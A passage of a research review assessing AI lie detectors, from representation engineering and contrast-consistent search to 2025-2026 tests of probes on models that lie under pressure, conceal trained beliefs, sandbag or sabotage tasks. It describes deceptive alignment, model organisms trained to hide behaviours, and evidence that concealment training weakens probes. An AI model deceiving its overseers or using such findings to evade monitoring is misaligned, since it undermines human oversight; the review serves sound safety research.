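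Zou and colleagues gave some reasons to expect representation engineering to work on more capable models. Representations seemed to be getting better structured, and larger models seemed to have better internal models of truth. They also preferred examples that were unlabelled or generated by the model, because these don't carry the biases of human annotators. They considered this important for extracting "superhuman representations", meaning concepts that a model represents better than people do. Burns had argued similarly for not using labels.

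But these reasons only make it more likely that a readable direction will exist. A model could have an excellent internal representation of truth and still have learned to keep its intentions out of that direction. Burns stated this limit in his post, where he assumed for the sake of argument that the future model doesn't try to hide what it represents. Zou and colleagues stated no such assumption, and their claims about future risks go further than his.

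### The risk appendix

These claims are in an appendix based on a questionnaire that asks researchers how their work could reduce or increase existential risk, the risk that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's last author and the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed the questionnaire with Mantas Mazeika in 2022.

The main danger Zou and colleagues discuss there is deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. They say their work makes this less likely and that "we now have traction on deceptive alignment", which they describe as historically the most intractable way for an AI to go rogue. In another answer, they say the work "directly reduces the existential risks posed by rogue AIs", particularly deceptively aligned ones.

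Zou and colleagues also explain why they believe the problem had become tractable. They write that people used to worry that AI systems could not understand human values. Once systems could follow instructions fairly well, many theorists began to worry instead that good behaviour proves little, because an AI could be pretending. Researchers call the first problem outer alignment and the second inner alignment. Zou and colleagues say they made progress on the first in earlier work and on the second in this paper, "as we can influence whether or not an AI lies".

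The argument depends on this last step, which relies on the steering experiments. Adding an honesty vector made a model tell the truth after its prompt had told it to lie, so the vector affects instructed lying. Deceptive alignment would involve a different kind of lie. Suppose a model would like to copy itself to another server but expects its developers to retrain it if they find out. When they ask about its plans, it says it has none. Nobody has told it to lie, and it is lying about its own intentions rather than a fact such as the height of a mountain. The vector might still detect this lie, or make the model confess when the developers add it. The experiments don't show whether it would, because none of them used a model that was hiding its goals.

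"Traction" is a vague word. If it means only initial progress on a problem that had seemed hopeless, a vector that controls instructed lies could reasonably count. The other answers are hard to read so weakly, since initial progress doesn't directly reduce a risk. Some of this confidence may come from the form itself. One question on the form is how the work is *intended* to reduce existential risk, which invites researchers to describe what they hope for. The form also opens with a note that no individual answer decides whether a work is relevant to reducing such risks.

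A later question is about how the work could speed up AI capabilities or bring existential risks closer. Zou and colleagues answer that people "may become less concerned about deceptive alignment", which could encourage developers or countries to race harder and so add to competitive pressure.

They deserve credit for publishing this warning, which also applies to their own wording. How much people relax depends on whether they believe researchers are making progress, and they may believe it even if it isn't true. The warning doesn't distinguish between two cases. If the detectors work on deceptive models, people who worry less have given up some caution they no longer need. If the detectors don't work, developers race harder and the original danger is as great as before.

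Zou and colleagues also say, in the appendix's final answer, that work on both alignment problems should continue but that people should give more attention to risks on which there has been less progress, such as competitive pressures and collective action problems. This advice is sensible if the progress on deceptive alignment is real, but a reader who followed it in October 2023 would have been relying on a detector whose error rate on lies had not been measured.

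### The announcement for a general audience

In a blog post for the Center for AI Safety, subtitled "Reading the minds of LLMs", Zou and colleagues told a wider audience that traits such as honesty and power-seeking "can be identified live at the point of output". They compared the method to an MRI scan showing which parts of a brain are active during a task. The word "live" is accurate in that the detector scores each token as the model writes it, but it also makes the method sound ready for monitoring.

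The post gives one general caveat, that more progress is needed before anyone achieves full transparency and control. It doesn't mention that the lie detector still needed a comprehensive evaluation, so a reader could conclude that the detector works and only needs to be extended to everything else.

The post also simplifies the method in a way that makes the evidence look stronger. It says that the researchers asked a model to answer a question truthfully, then to answer it with a lie, and compared the activations. For the paper's honesty vector, the researchers actually placed true statements after one of two instructions, and the model told no lies. The reported 90% accuracy is for telling those instructions apart, but under the post's description it would sound like a success rate for catching lies.

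### "Recently resolved"

The strongest endorsement of representation engineering came in *AI deception*, a survey partly aimed at policymakers that circulated as a preprint in 2023 and appeared in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024. The preprint discusses detection as one of several solutions to deception, and describes the CCS paper and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier as steps towards an "AI lie detector". It notes that Levinstein and Herrmann had raised reliability issues for both, but says that representation engineering, the method of Zou and colleagues, had "recently resolved" them.

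The preprint lists the representation engineering paper as an unpublished manuscript with a different subtitle, so the preprint's authors probably wrote this passage before the paper came out in October 2023. Hendrycks was an author of both, which would explain how they had seen the manuscript but also means the judgement was not independent.

The representation engineering paper doesn't support the judgement that the reliability issues were resolved. Levinstein and Herrmann had objected that earlier probes failed on negated statements and might not detect beliefs at all. The October 2023 version of the paper doesn't cite them, and the section in which Zou and colleagues present their lie detector includes no test on negated statements. The steering experiments are relevant to a different part of the critique, whether a model uses the information that a probe detects, but they aren't enough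 to resolve the reliability issues. The 2026 persona study found reliability problems in the method's own honesty probe.

The preprint is more cautious elsewhere. It says that existing methods for detecting deception are preliminary, and that controlling representations would be a robust way to combat deception if it became highly reliable. These statements are hard to reconcile with "resolved", and a reader looking for a quick summary could have come away with either view.

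The difference could matter for regulation. The preprint proposed legally requiring developers to delay releasing a system until reliable safety tests show that it is trustworthy. A regulator who believed that researchers had solved the reliability problem might see a clean reading from an honesty probe as such a test.

The survey's definition of deception also covers cases that even a perfect truth probe would miss. One example in the preprint comes from *Hoodwinked*, a text game in which a language model secretly plays a killer and the other players try to identify it. The model would say things like "It's so sad to see that Billy has died." The statement isn't false, so a probe would find no contradiction between the model's output and its activations. But such statements made players who had not seen the murder less likely to identify the killer.

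### Scott Alexander's essay

Around the start of 2024, Scott Alexander brought the claims to a large general readership in *The Road To Honest AI*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He explained representation engineering with an invented network whose circles light up in one colour for truth and another for lies, and said that the real version could serve as a "makeshift lie detector". "Makeshift" suggests something that works for now, and he treated the technique as a method for present models.

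He used it to settle a question he said he would have called philosophical a year earlier, whether a chatbot that invents a legal case is hallucinating or lying. "Turns out they're lying," he wrote, on the grounds that the honesty signal drops whenever a model hallucinates. But Zou and colleagues reported that their detector could respond to hallucinations, not that it always did, and they classed hallucination as an unintentional form of deception.

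The signal would have to measure lying and nothing else for a drop to show that a hallucinating model is lying. If it also drops for unfamiliar material or fiction, a made-up legal case would lower it without any intent to deceive. The detector's response to hallucinations could therefore equally be evidence that it isn't specific to lies. Tests on a similar detector later in 2024 suggested that it responded to more than lies.

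Alexander strengthened a smaller claim in the same way. A model playing a student reported a D−, but it had also given substantial probability to higher grades. Zou and colleagues said this indicated "the potential for dishonest behavior". In Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay, they "say that the AI was considering lying". But a model can spread probability over several grades without considering lying, and the spread could reflect uncertainty about which reply the story calls for.

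He was more careful about what the method meant for AI safety. On the optimistic side, being able to detect and control these vectors gives people many chances to notice that an AI is deceiving or plotting against them, and a powerful "surface-level patch" for suppressing the behaviour. On the pessimistic side, noticing a plot only helps if people take it seriously, and a patch may not last if nobody understands what produces the behaviour.

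Alexander also imagined a use that doesn't rely on the lie detector. Zou and colleagues had shown that they could edit what a model treats as fact, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Alexander suggested that developers might make an AI believe that pressing a red button would let it defeat humanity, leave the button unconnected, and trust the AI a little more if it didn't press the button. He added that they would still need to learn how to build an AI that reliably leaves the button alone before they had one clever enough to fight their patches. He was "impressed and encouraged" overall, but he didn't expect the pessimists to change their minds.

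The other half of the essay covers a lie detector with a much more definite time horizon. Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Jan Brauner and colleagues found that after a model has lied, its answers to unrelated questions change. For example, a model that has just lied is more likely to answer yes when asked whether blob fish can dance ballet under cucumbers made of dust storms. The method needs no access to activations, so someone could try it on a suspected scammer's chatbot.

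Alexander said the test-question detector was "not at all useful against future superintelligences", because they could read his post and answer no. He also explained how present-day scammers might defeat it, by training a chatbot to believe their false claims or to give the expected answers to the test questions. He didn't discuss how scammers might defeat the activation-based detector, although a model that believed their claims would defeat that one too, because its output would match its activations.

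### The later review of contrast-consistent search

OpenAI's alignment team was reportedly very excited about the CCS paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, called it "Very Dignified Work!" Earlier in 2022, he had written that humanity would probably fail to solve alignment and should at least fail with dignity, so he was praising the paper as a serious attempt without predicting that it would succeed.

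In January 2024, an alignment researcher published a long online review of the paper and Burns's post. The reviewer had expected the method to fail and was pleasantly surprised by the results in 2022. With hindsight, the reviewer called them "somewhat overstated" and said that CCS in its original form did not seem a particularly promising way to find out what a model knows. The reviewer acknowledged having done very little probing personally and having spent about eight hours on the review.

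The overstatements that the review identifies mostly concern points other than lying. One is that CCS doesn't reliably find a truth direction, though researchers learned this mostly from work published after the paper. The abstract and introduction also suggest that logical consistency drives the results, whereas later evidence pointed to the contrast pairs. Finally, the reviewer objected to the repeated statement that the method uses no labels, since Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which end of the direction meant "true". They disclosed this choice, but only in a sentence about evaluation.

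The same scoring rule affects a remark in the companion post, which the review otherwise praised as much more nuanced than the paper. Burns had written that before this work, it wasn't clear to him that anyone could classify statements from unlabelled activations "better than random chance". Under the paper's rule, no method can do worse than chance. The reviewer thought a fairer baseline would significantly reduce the headline figures but the results would generally hold. Roger's comparison supports this, since CCS still outperformed random probes.

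One commenter on the review put more of the blame on readers. Many people had "dramatically overrated" the results, the commenter wrote, because they misunderstood what the researchers had done and why the method worked, and expected it to work in many cases where it doesn't. The commenter thought the ideas in Burns's post were good but had received far more attention than they would have without this misunderstanding.

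Another commenter suggested that the paper was popular partly because it came out while the report on eliciting latent knowledge was still new and exciting. The commenter also thought it helped that the paper looked like interpretability research, then arguably the leading approach in the field, and that its clear mathematical treatment of truth appealed to a community interested in rational thinking. Someone objected to the word "interpretability", because training a probe to sort true statements from false ones doesn't necessarily help a person understand the model.

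The reviewer agreed that people had overrated the results, but thought they were no more overrated than other work that had gone viral in the same community. The first commenter thought the misconceptions about CCS had lasted longer than most, probably because the ideas behind it had held up. Researchers still had good reasons to want a method that works without labels, and this sustained an inflated view of the 2022 experiments.

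## Tests on models that have a reason to lie or were trained to

Burns and colleagues suggested in 2022 that active lying would make a good stress test for CCS, but had no set-up for running one. The main attempts to build such tests came in 2025 and 2026. Most of them evaluate probes that learn to recognise dishonesty directly, as the representation engineering detector did, so nobody has to compare the probe's reading with the model's output. These tests are still relevant to claim 3, that probes can catch lies, and also to claim 4 if the model has a reason to hide what it takes to be true.

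### What a valid test needs

Testing a lie detector requires answers that are known to be lies, but a model trained to lie may give false answers that aren't lies. Cooney and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is another colour. Training may instead have changed that belief or taught the model to output "green" as a reflex, and in either case it would be wrong to label the answer a lie.

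Strategic deception worries safety researchers most, but it is often hard to distinguish from other kinds by behaviour alone. Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty with examples from animals. An opossum that plays dead when it feels threatened is acting on instinct. A poker player's bluff is strategic because she bases it on what she expects her opponent to conclude. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. One could check whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, researchers can vary a language model's prompt and see whether its false answers change as a strategic liar's would.

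Role-play makes the labels even less certain. MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After an incident that only the agent knows about, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and expressionless face, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. If the model treats the exchange as fiction, it may not be trying to convince anyone of anything.

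A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. The researchers think telling Gemini it was Qwen changed its belief about its identity, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest answer.

A model's other answers can give evidence of what it believes. Researchers including Samuel Marks and Neel Nanda (2026) studied Chinese models trained to censor political topics. These models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the truth. Cooney also requires that the model hold the contrary belief in the same context in which it lies. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can show this. Smith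 and colleagues accept chains of thought as a sound source of labels for current models, but relying on them means that any lie the model doesn't spell out is labelled honest.

These tests have a circular problem, because anyone who proves that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie by other means. Valid tests can therefore include only lies that at least one method can detect, and their results may overstate how well probes would work on the rest.

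The lies should also have varied motives, because a probe might otherwise learn to recognise one motive. Cooney's test set for prompted lies, Varied Deception, has 64 prompts that induce lying and 64 that encourage honesty. The prompts that induce lying use pressure, role-play, direct orders and other means, and half of them also tell the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The set uses general-knowledge questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

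Finally, the honest answers should, as far as possible, differ from the lies only in honesty. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about one subject perfectly separated lies from honest answers on two others. But every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports a worse case, in which a detector that reads only text had learned to tell models apart. It caught 89% of deliberately poor answers in a test that mixed different models, but 2% when the honest answers came from the same model as the poor ones.

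*Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a model with this kind of control built in. It was trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny this goal when they ask about it. With users marked as free, it behaves like the original model.

### Lies that nobody ordered

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems for deception, tested whether a probe trained on a model instructed to be dishonest could detect lies told without such an instruction. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the Apollo researchers used logistic regression to fit the probe to the training pairs from representation engineering, in which the same statement follows an honest instruction and a deceptive one.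 They cut off the end of each statement, leaving, for example, "The blue whale is the", so that the probe had to use the instruction's effect on the activations and couldn't rely on whether the full statement was true.

One of the tests simulated insider trading. The model plays a trading bot called Alpha, receives a confidential tip, and may trade on it against company policy. If it does, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The model has a reason to lie but is not told to. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as this one and one on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. AUROC here is the chance that the probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer.

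This result is good evidence for claim 3, because the signal carried over from instructed dishonesty to lies the model told without being instructed to. It is weaker evidence for claim 4. Smith and colleagues point out that the scenario gives the model an elaborate persona, so the model may be writing the part of a deceptive character. The boss doesn't exist, and the real user knows about the trade.

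The reported detection rate also needs a correction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their monitor's alarm threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across responses. When the threshold was set using one average score per response, as the paper describes, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the correction leaves it unchanged.

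The probe also sometimes flagged honest answers and fiction, as earlier honesty probes had, and it worked better on some models than on others. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on a varied set of dishonest models. Cooney notes that probes of this type did poorly in those tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together. Success at steering a model towards honesty is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will detect lies. Zou and colleagues had relied on such steering when they claimed progress on deceptive alignment.

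### Kinds of lie that the probe has not seen

*Liars' Bench*, a November 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks, collects lies and honest answers from open models. It includes these settings:

| Setting | What the model does | Reason for calling it a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Misjudges a true-false statement after an order to deceive | It otherwise judges the statement correctly |
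| Harm pressure, choice | Picks a wrong answer for a user with harmful aims | It picks the right one under neutral conditions |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | Tells such a user that it doesn't know the answer | It does know the answer |
| Convincing game | Claims the opposite of its established description of itself | The claim contradicts that description |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | Its other answers assume a gender |
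| Soft trigger | Does badly on yes-no questions when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase | It does better without the phrase |

Cooney reports that the Apollo probe and the detector that asks unrelated questions both performed close to chance in many of these settings. This counts against claim 3 as a general statement about lies. The gender-secret setting also bears on claim 4, because its model was trained to conceal something.

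Some of the labels are doubtful. The harm-pressure questions come from a set about hazardous knowledge, and Cooney estimates that roughly a third of its answer key may be wrong or ambiguous. If a model switches from a wrong answer in the key to the correct one, the benchmark counts this as a lie. The results of an automated check of one model's answers in the choice setting conflicted with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. In an earlier version of this setting, Smith and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

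In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used the benchmark to test whether a probe learns about lying in general. They trained small neural-network probes on instructed deception in four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, then applied them to three other kinds of lie without retraining. With the most data and full access to the activations, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on the others.

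In Llama 3.3 70B, the loss was smallest for the convincing game, at 0.18. Prompts in that setting can also tell the model to lie, so the probe may have been picking up the instruction. The loss was largest for harm-pressure choices, where AUROC fell to 0.49, about the same as guessing. The doubtful labels can't fully explain a score that low. If every disagreement in Cooney's check marked a wrong label, a perfect detector would agree with 66% of the "lie" labels and 87% of the "honest" ones, giving an AUROC of about 0.77.

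More training data tended to make the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie, which suggests that they were learning features specific to instructed deception. Much of the success on instructed deception didn't require activations, since probes given only the text of the question and reply scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. High scores on instructed lies are therefore weak evidence for claim 3, and the transfer results show that claim 4 needs separate tests.

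Fine-tuned lie detectors have the same problem as probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models to detect lies. On unfamiliar cases, these barely outperformed models given only a prompt describing the task.

### One probe or several

If probes learn specific kinds of deception, it might be better to build a separate probe for each. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of selecting tokens. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%.

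They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and giving a partial truth, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 |
| The best single probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 |
| The best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure overstates the benefit of specialised probes, because the researchers picked the winner for each dataset after seeing its score there. Even if all 16 probes were equally good, different ones would win on different datasets by chance. To check for this, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice, so the differences aren't just noise. But in tests written for the 16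 kinds of deception, the matching probe came in the top three only half of the time, so knowing the kind of deception helps but doesn't reliably tell you which probe to use.

Specialising the probe fixed a false alarm in one example, where the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew of software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. When the model answered truthfully, the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained to detect overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe responds when the model fails to say what its role calls for. Later, von Klinski and colleagues measured a similar confusion between honesty and obedience.

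*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on other types of truth failed to detect sycophantic lies, which agree with the user, and lies told where the usual expectation of a true answer is reversed. But a probe trained on all the types together did well on every one, which is a reason not to abandon the single detector. This result supports a broader version of claim 1, since one direction can separate true from false in very different settings. It helps with claim 3 only if the training data includes the kinds of lie that matter, and nobody has labelled examples of a capable model hiding its own plans.

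The same work found that probes transferred better between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in chat models. The training that turns a base model into a chat model apparently moves sycophancy away from the shared direction. This is relevant to claim 4 because it suggests that training can change how a lie appears in the activations even when nobody is trying to evade a probe.

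### Models with verified hidden beliefs

Cooney surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait, and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to lie about. Many are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Even without any special training, it admitted to habits it didn't have, such as inventing citations or promoting itself, when answering 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two recent Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%.

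The June 2026 study therefore built 13 new organisms from those two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. The researchers described a hidden behaviour in a prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and had another AI model lightly edit them. They then removed the prompt and trained the model on the edited text. One organism believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. Others make up citations on AI safety or avoid giving recipes that contain meat.

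The researchers checked that the trained organisms held these beliefs by discarding any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested whether the beliefs affected tasks unlike those in training. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, a gender organism used the feminine form "allée". The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of such cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. A memorised denial wouldn't produce these effects, so the evidence of belief is much better than in most earlier tests.

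The study compared four detectors. The first is the Apollo probe, and the second is a new probe called Did-You-Lie, which reads the activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. The third uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, and the fourth is another AI model that reads the reasoning and the answer. The study set thresholds for the first three so that each flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

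| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AI judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But this comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had verified the models' beliefs by reading their reasoning, which the judge could also read.

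The Apollo probe's two scores on trained lies are compatible. An AUROC of 0.75 means that it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but few lies can have scored high enough to cross the threshold. For example, a detector that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52. To set a threshold that makes better use of the ranking, an auditor would need known lies from the same model.

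Cooney also gave the original gender prompts to an ordinary Qwen model, with no added training, to test whether training caused the decline. The Apollo probe did no better than guessing there either, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the model is prompted or trained to tell it, which is evidence against claim 3. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so training probably did cause its decline on the trained one. This is the most direct evidence so far against claim 4, because the same behaviour became harder to detect once the model had learned to conceal it.

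This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the model organisms learned to lie by imitating transcripts, and the original gender prompt told the model that it was "the policy" to deny knowing the user's gender. A model that developed its own goals in training and lied to protect them might represent its lies differently, and could be easier or harder to catch.

The results on prompted lies were more encouraging. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlations between capability and detector accuracy ran from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that accuracy always rose with capability. This supports claim 3 for prompted lies and is some evidence for the early hope that better models would be easier to read. It is unknown whether the trend extends to trained lies.

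Cooney distinguishes two uses for a detector. In the strong use, the detector would justify statements such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model doesn't believe it has a certain goal". In the weak use, it would be one of several tools in an audit, and would be useful even if it responded to misbehaviour in general. According to the study, current methods are far from supporting the strong use, but the weak use is still plausible.

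### Concealed answers that stay readable

The best recent evidence for probes comes from *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026), a preprint by a single author at a software company. The paper applies the idea behind the Concealed Information Test, a forensic method, to multiple-choice questions. In the forensic test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

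The method records the activation at the end of each answer option. On questions that the model is known to answer correctly, it averages the difference between the right option and the wrong ones:

w = average of (x_right − average x_wrong)

Each option on a new question then gets a score, w · x, and the model is said to recognise the option with the highest score. A detector subtracts the score of the model's answer from that highest score. In an invented example, Canberra scores 2.1 and Sydney 0.4. The difference is 1.7 if the model answers "Sydney", which suggests concealment, and 0 if it answers "Canberra".

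When eight models were prompted to answer against what they knew, the readout identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it did so 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. This contrast matters for claim 2 because a readout that tracked how plausible an answer sounds should also have worked on the unknown questions. When Dingeto used a technique that removes knowledge from a model, accuracy on the affected questions fell from 85% to 39%, close to the level for questions the model had never known.

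Dingeto also guarded against probes that succeed by reading the model's output and reversing it. This works on questions with only two options, because the right answer is always the opposite of a lie. One probe for two-option questions reached 98.5%, then fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The readout for questions with more options passed the same test.

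The most favourable result compares this readout with a detector that uses only the model's output probabilities. Gemma 2 9B answered the same known questions once honestly and once under a prompt to conceal. Dingeto then grouped the concealed answers by how confidently the model gave them. When the model gave wrong answers with low confidence, the output-based detector had an almost perfect AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.99. As the wrong answers became more confident, they looked more like honest ones, and the detector's AUC fell to 0.68. The internal readout's AUC stayed near 0.95 throughout.

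This strongly supports claims 2 and 3 in this setting, because the activations revealed the known answer where the output gave few clues. But the evidence comes from one model and from prompted concealment, so it provides little evidence about claim 4. The readout also recovered concealed answers from models trained to underperform, with 85% to 93% accuracy on three of them. It was harder to distinguish concealed answers from answers the model didn't know. On one trained model, the internal detector reached an AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.645 for a detector based on outputs. These models may also be following a learned trigger, without any reason to mislead anyone. Developers can train a model to defeat internal readouts of this kind.

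*Telling FIBS* tested whether probes could detect sabotage by AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent secretly pursues a harmful goal alongside its assigned work. In two model families, almost every probe improved with model size, and most had an AUROC above 0.90 on the largest models. These results extend claim 3 from false statements to covert actions. They fit the weaker of Cooney's two uses, since a probe can flag sabotage without establishing what the model believes.
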